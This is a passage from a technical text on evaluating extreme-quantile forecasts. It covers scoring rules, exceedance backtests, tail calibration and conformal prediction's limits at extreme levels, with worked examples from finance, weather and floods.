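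| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |

The average loss is 3.1, so the score is twice that, 6.2. In the interval version, the width of 8 contributes 0.8, the miss of 4 contributes 4.0 and the median contributes 4.5. These add up to 9.3, and dividing by 1.5 gives 6.2 again. The interval version also shows how much of the score comes from width and how much from misses.

With more and more evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score:

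CRPS = the integral over z of (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})².

The CRPS gives very little weight to the far tail. For a correct standard normal forecast, quantile levels above 0.99 contribute about 0.05 per cent of the expected CRPS.

The logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, penalises outcomes given almost no probability more heavily than the weighted interval score does. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. The first had a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and the second had a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first had the better logarithmic score because its heavier tail made 190 less implausible. The second had the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better), because its quantiles were closer to 190. The second forecast was arguably more useful for planning hospital beds, although both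 0.95-quantiles, 118 and 128, were far too low.

### How many exceedances a test needs

The most direct check on a single quantile is to count exceedances. In 1,000 independent forecasts of a 0.999-quantile, a correct forecaster expects one exceedance but sees none 37 per cent of the time. If the true exceedance rate is twice the stated one, the chance of seeing none is still 13.5 per cent, so the absence of exceedances is only weak evidence that the forecast is correct.

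The table shows what a test can achieve if it rejects forecasts with too many exceedances and has at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a correct forecast.

| Forecasts of the 0.999-quantile | Expected exceedances | Reject at | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 or more | 14% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10 or more | 54% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 16 or more | 84% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 29 or more | 97% |

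A backtest needs about ten expected exceedances to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an exceedance rate twice the intended one. It needs roughly 30 if the rate is 50 per cent too high and 165 if it is 20 per cent too high. With fewer than three expected exceedances, a test at the 5 per cent level cannot reject an overcautious quantile, because even a correct forecast then has a more than 5 per cent chance of producing no exceedances.

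### Backtests for value-at-risk

Banks have run such tests for decades and call them backtesting. The Basel rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), sort banks' risk models into three zones by their number of exceedances in 250 days. At the 0.99 level, up to four exceedances put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone and ten or more in the red zone. The error rates in the BIS tables imply the following chances.

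| True coverage | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank whose losses exceed the stated quantile twice as often as they should still falls in the green zone 44 per cent of the time. A model reliably falls in the red zone only if its exceedance rate is about five times too high. These thresholds are reasonable for setting penalties because they almost never penalise a correct model, but a green result is weak evidence that a model is good.

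Academic studies mostly use two likelihood-ratio tests. Kupiec's test compares the observed share of exceedances with the stated one. With v exceedances in n forecasts and π = v/n, its statistic is

LR = 2 ln[π^v (1 − π)^(n−v) / (p^v (1 − p)^(n−v))],

and the test rejects at the 5 per cent level when LR is above 3.84, a limit that comes from the chi-squared distribution and is valid for large samples. The approximation fails when exceedances are scarce. With 2,000 forecasts at p = 0.001 and no exceedances, LR is 4.0, so the test rejects, although a correct forecast produces this result 13.5 per cent of the time. Including rejections for too many exceedances, the true false-alarm rate is about 15 per cent. Exact binomial probabilities avoid the problem and are easy to compute.

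Christoffersen's independence test checks whether an exceedance is more likely on the day after another one, which would mean that the forecast reacts too slowly to changes in risk. Suppose that 1,000 forecasts at the 0.99 level have exactly ten exceedances, so Kupiec's test does not reject. If two of the ten come directly after another exceedance, the independence statistic is 9.0, above the critical value of 3.84. With only one such pair, it is 3.0 and the test does not reject. The test also misses clusters whose exceedances are two or more days apart. Adding the Kupiec and Christoffersen statistics gives a joint test of conditional coverage, and *GARCH-UGH* (2021), a study of extreme value-at-risk, reports both the unconditional and joint tests.

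The appropriate tests depend on what is being forecast. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) recommends both tests for forecasts of the next day's risk. A fixed long-run quantile does not describe the risk on any particular day, so its exceedances can cluster in volatile periods even if the quantile is correct.

Regulators and risk managers also want to check a model as the data arrive, but repeating an ordinary test every day inflates the false-alarm rate. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) studies a recent alternative that works like a bet against the forecast. To test a 0.999-quantile forecast against a suspected exceedance rate of 0.002, the bettor starts with a stake of 1, doubles it at each exceedance and reduces it by 0.1 per cent after each non-exceedance. If the true exceedance rate is the stated 0.001, the expected stake stays at 1, and the chance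 that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. A risk manager can therefore check the stake every day and reject the forecast as soon as it reaches 20.

The wait is again long. If the true rate is 0.002, the logarithm of the stake grows by about 0.00039 per forecast on average, so the stake takes roughly 7,700 forecasts, or 30 years of trading days, to reach 20. Oestmann and Dickhaus use a similar calculation to find lower bounds on the sample size for backtests of expected shortfall.

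These are all validation tests, which check whether a single forecast is correct. *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes them from comparative tests, which check whether one forecast is more accurate than another, and develops tests that use many assets at once. Using more assets gives more exceedances, but a market crash produces many of them on the same day, so they provide less information than the same number of independent exceedances would.

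Forecasts are usually compared with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the difference in average pinball loss by its standard error. At extreme levels this test can be even weaker than counting exceedances, because the loss also depends on how far outcomes lie above the forecasts, which adds noise. Suppose the outcome is exponential and one forecaster issues the true 0.999-quantile, 6.9, while another issues 6.2, which outcomes exceed twice as often. By a normal approximation, the test needs about 40,000 forecasts to identify the better forecaster four times in five, compared with about 10,000 for the exceedance count.

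### Judging only the extreme cases

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only on the occasions when an extreme event happened can rank a deliberately bad forecast above a perfect one. The practice is tempting because there are so few extremes. Newspapers judge forecasters this way after financial crises, and an Italian court did something similar in 2012, when it convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning of the L'Aquila earthquake. They were acquitted in 2015.

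In their simulation, the outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3, both normal. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and issues the correct distribution around it. The unconditional forecaster always issues the standard normal. The extremist also knows the predictable part but shifts the correct distribution up by 2.5. The table gives average scores over 10,000 cases, and lower scores are better.

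| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist, who adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast, beats the perfect forecaster when only the top 5 per cent of outcomes are scored. This is because the score ignores the other 95 per cent of cases, in which the extremist's forecast was far too high. Restricting the cases in this way multiplies the score by a weight of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The forecast with the best expected score is then the true distribution restricted to values above the threshold, so a forecaster does best by declaring an extreme event certain every time. The distortion is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. If they were almost fully predictable, adding 2.5 would worsen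 the score even for extreme outcomes.

Selecting cases by their forecasts is comparatively harmless. For example, an evaluator can validly take all the days on which a model gave at least a 20 per cent chance of a flood and count the floods that followed.

The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps every case and puts the weight inside the integral instead:

twCRPS = the integral over z of w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})².

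If w(z) is 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it, the score uses only the part of the forecast above r. When the outcome is below r, the score is the integral of (1 − F(z))² from r upwards, which penalises a forecaster who put too much probability above r. This penalty keeps the score proper, and the extremist again ranks last.

The heat forecasts for 2022 show the same reversal in real data. The statistically corrected physical ensemble missed 9 to 16 per cent of record temperatures, about as few as WeatherNext 2, but the corrected ensemble achieved this partly by predicting too many records. Wessel and colleagues also computed the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast probability of a record, over all cases three days ahead. On this measure, the corrected ensemble was 14 per cent better than the raw ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 was 24 per cent better than the raw ensemble.

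Threshold weighting does not add information, however. In the simulation, the perfect and unconditional forecasts have almost the same weighted score, 0.018 and 0.019. Lerch and colleagues also tested whether weighted scores help distinguish a normal distribution from a Student's t with the same variance, in samples with five expected outcomes in the tail. Far out in the tail, one-sided tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score were much more powerful than those based on weighted scores. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. When one of two distributions is exactly true, the most powerful test uses the full likelihood, and the logarithmic score comes close to that. In practice, both forecasts are usually wrong, and the one with the better centre may have the worse tail. A weighted score is still useful in that case because it measures the part of the forecast that the user cares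 about.

### Why scores cannot pin down the tail index

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that for any proper score, however it is weighted, a forecast can have a much heavier tail than the true distribution and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

The proof uses mixtures. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a larger tail index. A mixture forecast with weight λ on H and 1 − λ on G has the tail index of H, however small λ is, because H supplies nearly all the probability far enough out in the tail. But the expected score changes only gradually with λ. If the mixture were the true distribution, a proper score would rate it at least as highly as G. The expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected scores under G and H, so any loss to G when G is true must be offset by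 a gain over G when H is true. That gain is limited and has a weight of only λ, so the loss shrinks to zero with λ.

For example, suppose the true distribution is exponential with mean 1, and the forecast gives 1 per cent of its weight to a GPD with scale 1 and ξ = 0.5.

| | True distribution | Mixture forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected CRPS | 0.500000 | 0.500006 |
| 0.999-quantile | 6.9 | 7.5 |
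| 0.9999-quantile | 9.2 | 18.0 |
| 0.999999-quantile | 13.8 | 198 |

The highest quantile is 14 times too large, but the difference in CRPS is too small to notice. Allen and colleagues show that using several scores together does not help.

A related argument shows that no scoring rule for an estimate of ξ alone can always give the true index the best expected score. If one did, the smaller index would score better under G and the larger one under H. Expected scores change linearly with the mixing weight, so the two indices would tie at some mixture of G and H. But that mixture has the larger index, which should therefore score strictly better.

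The theorem implies that a near-perfect score does not guarantee a correct tail index ξ. Scores often still separate a heavy tail from a light one, given two fixed forecasts and enough data. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users mostly want a high quantile and need ξ only to estimate it, and a quantile does have a proper score. The remaining problem is that few observations exceed a high quantile. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives both caveats for its own evaluation of pretrained models for tabular data.

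### Tail calibration

Since scores cannot resolve this, Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail's calibration directly. They choose a high threshold t and ask two questions.

The occurrence ratio is the number of outcomes that exceed a threshold t divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t over all cases. If the probabilities add up to 20 and 30 outcomes exceed t, the ratio is 1.5, and the forecasts understate the risk.

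The second concerns severity. For each outcome y above t, compute

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

the level of the outcome within the part of the forecast above t. If a forecast gives a 2 per cent chance of exceeding 10 and a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding 16, an outcome of 16 has z = 0.75. These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many lie close to 1, the forecast tail is too light.

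A single curve combines the two checks. For each s between 0 and 1, it shows

R(s) = the number of exceedances with z ≤ s, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t.

A forecast is tail calibrated if R(s) approaches s for every s as the threshold t rises. This requires checking both the occurrence and the severity of exceedances. A forecast that halves every tail probability above t passes the severity check but fails the occurrence check. Conversely, a forecast can predict the right overall number of exceedances but assign the risk to the wrong days, and it then gets the sizes of the exceedances wrong.

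Allen and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration, meaning evenly spread values of F(y), does not imply tail calibration, although auto-calibration does. For outcomes whose excesses follow a GPD in the limit, and under some conditions on the forecasts, tail calibration amounts to having the right shape and scale. But it does not measure sharpness. In one example, each outcome is exponential with its own known rate, and the pooled outcomes have a power-law tail with ξ = 0.25. A forecaster who ignores the rates and always issues the power law is just as tail calibrated as one who uses them. To see the difference, one has to group the cases by a predictor and draw the curve for each group.

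Allen and colleagues applied the check to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 European stations. They used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, near the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles, so roughly 2,400, 800 and 400 outcomes lay above them. The raw physical ensemble was badly calibrated in the tail, and worse at higher thresholds. Correcting it statistically, with either a logistic or a GEV distribution, made the forecasts much more reliable overall, but only the GEV version did well in the tail. The logistic tail was too light. The logistic version nevertheless had a CRPS about 1 per cent better, so choosing by CRPS would have favoured the forecast with the wrong tail.

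Even the GEV forecasts failed some formal tests. The test of severity rejected them at 5 and 10 millimetres, and the test of occurrence narrowly rejected them at 15, with a p-value of 0.04. These p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat all cases as independent, and neighbouring stations on the same rainy day are not. There is no single test for the combined curve yet.

Checking several thresholds matters because a forecast can understate extremes more as the threshold rises. The physical ensemble understated the number of heat records in 2022, with an occurrence ratio of 1.48, but its ratio at the 90th percentile was only 1.14. WeatherNext 2 also did well on severity, with values within 0.02 of an even spread.

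The number of exceedances needed depends on what is being tested. With N independent exceedances, the occurrence ratio has a relative standard error of about 1/√N, which is 5 per cent for 400 exceedances and 32 per cent for ten. Errors in severity are harder to detect. Suppose the true excesses follow a GPD with ξ = 0.25 and the forecast has an exponential tail of the same scale. The two distribution functions never differ by more than about 0.06, and the 5 per cent critical value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the usual test for an even spread, falls to that level only with about 470 exceedances. Collecting that many takes about 47,000 independent forecasts at the 0.99 level and 470,000 at the 0.999 level. Weather services can come near these numbers by pooling stations and days, but a bank with one portfolio or a central bank with quarterly data cannot.

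Forecasters can also account for tail calibration when fitting a model. Training on a threshold-weighted score does not guarantee a calibrated tail, so *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) proposes adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training score. The penalty still has to be computed at a threshold that enough training outcomes exceed.

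## Conformal correction and its limit at extreme levels

A forecaster can use held-out outcomes to correct a forecast as well as test it. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, measures a model's errors on cases left out of the fit and adjusts later forecasts by a suitable quantile of those errors. The corrected forecasts have guaranteed coverage on average, even if the model is badly wrong. But at extreme levels, the guarantee requires more held-out cases than most forecasters have.

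### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, applied this idea to fitted quantiles. For an interval that should miss at most a share α of outcomes, the procedure has five steps:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and m held-out cases.
2. Fit the α/2- and (1 − α/2)-quantiles to the training set by any method.
3. For each held-out case, compute how far the outcome y lies outside the fitted interval, d = max(lower end − y, y − upper end). This distance, known as a conformity score, is negative when y lies inside.
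4. Sort the m distances from smallest to largest and take the one with rank (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up. Call it c.
5. For a new case, lower the bottom of the fitted interval by c and raise the top by c.

Suppose α = 0.1, m = 99 and only 84 of the 99 held-out outcomes lie inside their fitted intervals. The required rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so c is the tenth largest distance. If that distance is 1.5, a fitted interval from 20 to 32 widens to 18.5 to 33.5. If 95 outcomes had been inside, the tenth largest distance would have been negative and the interval would have shrunk.

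To see why this works, add the new case's own distance to the other 99. If all 100 cases are alike, the new distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The corrected interval contains the new outcome exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90 per cent. In general,

1 − α ≤ Pr(the interval contains the new outcome) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m + 1),

where the upper limit requires that no two distances are equal. The argument uses only ranks, so it holds for any distribution, including heavy tails, and for any fitted model.

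Conformal correction assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but data with a trend, a structural break or clustered extremes generally are not.

Romano and colleagues tested the method on 11 data sets with a target coverage of 90 per cent. The table gives averages over 20 random splits of each data set, with outcomes divided by their mean absolute value.

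| Method | Average length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast by a neural network, constant correction | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| The same, with the correction scaled by estimated spread | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 1.49 | 88.51% |
| Quantile network, corrected | 1.40 | 90.05% |
| Quantile forest, uncorrected | 2.23 | 92.62% |
| Quantile forest, corrected | 1.41 | 90.33% |

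The correction fixed the network's mild under-coverage, which was far smaller than in some of Bai and colleagues' experiments. It also shortened the forest's intervals, which had been too wide, by more than a third, partly because cross-validation chose less extreme quantiles for the initial fit. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that the correction typically gave shorter intervals than a similar method published the same year.

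The guarantee covers the interval as a whole, so most of the misses may fall in one tail. To guarantee coverage in the upper tail alone, one fits only the (1 − α)-quantile, uses d = y − Q̂(1 − α|x) and adds c to the fitted quantile. Correcting each end of an interval separately lengthened the network's intervals from 1.40 to 1.58. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) gives the two tails different error rates, so that an investor can demand more protection against losses than against unexpected gains. It recommends keeping negative distances, because setting them to zero prevents the correction from tightening a bound that is too cautious.

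### Average and conditional coverage

A guarantee of 95 per cent coverage on average can hide complete failure in a small group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. If 5 per cent of patients are under 25, the predictions can be wrong for all of them and still have 95 per cent coverage overall, provided they are right for everyone else.

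The correction can leave such gaps because it adds the same c at every x. Suppose that outcomes are exponential, with a mean of 1 in half the cases and 2 in the other half, and that the model predicts the same quantile for both groups. With many held-out cases, the corrected 0.99-quantile is about 7.9 for both. Outcomes exceed it in 2 per cent of cases in the second group but only 0.04 per cent in the first. A better quantile model would reduce this gap without changing the guarantee on average coverage.

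Ideally, coverage would be at least 1 − α at every x. Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions. Any method with this guarantee produces intervals of infinite average length at almost every x that has probability zero, and every value of a continuous predictor has probability zero.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. They pick one such x and change the outcome's distribution at that point only, spreading it evenly over a range of width R. The sample almost certainly contains no case with exactly this x, so the change does not affect the interval. But the interval must have an average length of at least (1 − α)R to cover a share 1 − α of the new distribution, and R can be arbitrarily large.

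The proof depends on allowing the distribution to jump at a single point. If the distribution changes smoothly with x, nearby cases are informative and conditional coverage is possible in the limit of large samples. Barber and colleagues also considered a compromise that requires coverage of 1 − α in every group making up at least a share δ of the population. They proved that no method can do this with intervals much shorter than those from ordinary conformal prediction at the stricter error rate αδ. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, that means 99.5 per cent intervals. Guarantees for a limited set of groups chosen in advance are more practical, but each group needs enough held-out cases of its own.

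### The 1/(m + 1) limit

With 99 held-out cases, a 99 per cent bound uses the distance with rank 99, the largest. A 99.5 per cent bound would need rank 99.5, rounded up to 100, and there is no hundredth distance. The procedure then sets c to infinity. This happens whenever (1 − α)(m + 1) is greater than m, that is, whenever

α < 1/(m + 1).

An infinite bound satisfies the guarantee but is useless as a forecast.

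The limit also applies to any other rule that always turns m outcomes into a finite upper bound. Suppose a sequence contains, in random order, m ordinary values and one value larger than any bound the rule would give for them. The sequence is exchangeable, and that large value comes last with probability 1/(m + 1). When it does, the bound computed from the first m values fails, so the rule cannot guarantee an error rate below 1/(m + 1).

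Assuming independent draws helps only a little. If each outcome takes a huge value with probability 1/(m + 1) and one ordinary value otherwise, the chance of m ordinary outcomes followed by a huge one is about 0.37/(m + 1), and no rule that always gives a finite bound can guarantee a lower error rate.

Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data by refitting the model for every candidate outcome. The limit is then 1/(n + 1), where n is the total number of cases. Tibshirani and colleagues show that no method that ignores the order of the data can do better. Any such method that guarantees coverage for all exchangeable data must be equivalent to ranking the new case among all n + 1 cases and including an outcome when the share of cases that rank at least as high exceeds α. The new case counts towards its own share, so the share is always at least 1/(n + 1), and the method includes every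 possible outcome when α is smaller than that.

| Target coverage | Held-out cases for a finite bound | Held-out cases if c is the tenth largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 999 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 9,999 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99,999 |

For daily data, 9,999 cases take 27 years to collect, in addition to the data for fitting the model.

Bounds from the minimum sample sizes are unstable because the guarantee also averages over possible held-out sets. With independent cases and the minimum size, there is a 14 per cent chance that outcomes will exceed the corrected quantile more than twice as often as intended. With ten times as many cases (the last column), the chance is about 0.5 per cent.

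### Extreme conformal prediction

Olivier Pasche, Henry Lam and Sebastian Engelke go beyond the limit in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* by assuming a shape for the tail of the distances. For an upper bound, the method works as follows:

1. Fit an extreme quantile model to the training data, such as a GPD regression, and compute the distances d = y − Q̂(1 − α|x) for the held-out cases.
2. Fit a GPD to the distances above a high threshold. The experiments used their 0.95-quantile.
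3. Choose two smaller error rates, α₁ and α₂, with (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) at least 1 − α.
4. Compute a confidence interval with coverage 1 − α₂ for the (1 − α₁)-quantile of the distances, and add its upper end to the fitted quantile.

For α = 0.001, the two rates can each be about 0.0005. The new distance is at or below the true 0.9995-quantile with probability 99.95 per cent, and the upper end of the confidence interval is at or above that quantile with at least the same probability. The two events are independent, so both happen with probability at least 99.9 per cent.

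The proof requires the confidence interval to have its stated coverage, which is not guaranteed in a finite sample. The usual theory also requires the threshold to be an intermediate quantile, which moves further into the tail as the sample grows, but a threshold fixed at the 0.95 level does not. In their review, Engelke and colleagues say the method has asymptotic coverage under certain assumptions. Ordinary conformal prediction needs no assumption about the tail, but at these levels its guaranteed bound is infinite.

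Using the upper end of a confidence interval makes the bound cautious. In the earlier example of Weissman's formula, with ξ = 0.5 and 50 tail observations, the estimated 0.9995-quantile had a standard error of 33 per cent. If the distances have the same kind of tail, the upper end of a 99.95 per cent interval is typically about three times the estimate. New distances would then exceed a typical bound about 20 times less often than the target rate of 0.001. This caution protects against the occasional held-out set that gives a much lower estimate.

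Pasche and colleagues tested several versions in simulations with ten predictors, Student's t noise and 1,000 to 10,000 held-out cases, at error rates from 0.001 down to 0.00001. The classical bound was infinite in most settings. Using the GPD estimate without a confidence interval gave too little coverage in small samples and at the highest levels. The most cautious version, based on the profile likelihood, reached the target on average in every setting when the initial quantiles were exactly right. When they came from a neural network, it fell slightly short in only one setting, the most extreme level with the largest sample. A badly chosen linear model also had enough average coverage, but its errors at individual x remained.

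At an error rate of 0.00001, the profile likelihood calculation failed numerically in up to 85 per cent of runs with 1,000 held-out cases, but in at most 2 per cent with 3,163. The recommended remedy is to change the threshold slightly or, if that fails, to use a bootstrap interval, which is usually a little less conservative.

Pasche and colleagues tested the method on one-day-ahead flood forecasts for the Aare at Bern. They fitted several quantile models to data from 1939 to 1951, used the next ten years for the correction and tested the bounds on the following 38 years. Because floods are more common in late spring and summer, they gave more weight to held-out days from the same season as the forecast, which reduced the effective sample size. At the 99.9 per cent level, the classical bound was still infinite with five years of held-out data, or about 1,826 days, although 999 equally weighted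 cases would have been enough for a finite bound.

The extreme version gave finite bounds with at least the target coverage for every model at every level above 95 per cent. This is useful evidence against under-coverage at the 0.999 level, where a correct bound should have about 14 exceedances in 38 years, but much weaker evidence at the 0.9999 level, where only 1.4 are expected. The study left out the years after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed substantially, and seasonal weights do not protect against such a change.

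### Time series that change

Other methods update the correction as new outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès introduced the best-known one in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Earlier work had dealt with a single shift between the held-out data and the new cases, whereas theirs allows the distribution to keep changing. After each forecast, the method adjusts the error rate it uses for the next one:

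αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.005.

This keeps the long-run share of misses close to α for any sequence of outcomes. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee, because it holds only on average over the series. For example, a forecaster could achieve 90 per cent coverage by giving an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth.

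At extreme levels, the rule can produce long runs of infinite bounds. With α = 0.001, γ = 0.005 and 10,000 held-out cases, a single miss lowers the working rate from 0.001 to about −0.004. Each hit adds 0.000005, so the bound stays infinite for more than 800 forecasts.

Controlling the miss count this tightly also makes the bounds less accurate when the data are stable. In 10,000 independent forecasts with an error rate of exactly 0.001, the number of misses has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.2. To keep the count closer to 10 than chance would, a rule has to move the bound away from its correct value. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that this loss of accuracy begins when the permitted gap between the observed and target miss rates shrinks faster than 1/√T over T forecasts. With a looser limit, one can use ordinary conformal prediction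 and override it only when the miss count is about to break the limit. For independent data, the accumulated coverage error then grows no faster than with ordinary conformal prediction.

Current tests of these methods mostly use moderate levels. *RareCP* (2026) compares eight methods at a target coverage of 80 per cent, including a new one that retrieves past cases from similar conditions. For TiRex forecasts of an hourly solar series, the new method, the Gibbs and Candès rule and equal weighting of past cases all had coverage of 79 to 80 per cent, but the new method's interval score was 0.48, compared with 0.74 for the other two (lower is better). Choosing relevant past cases can make intervals more efficient at the same coverage, but it also leaves fewer cases for estimating the correction at extreme levels.
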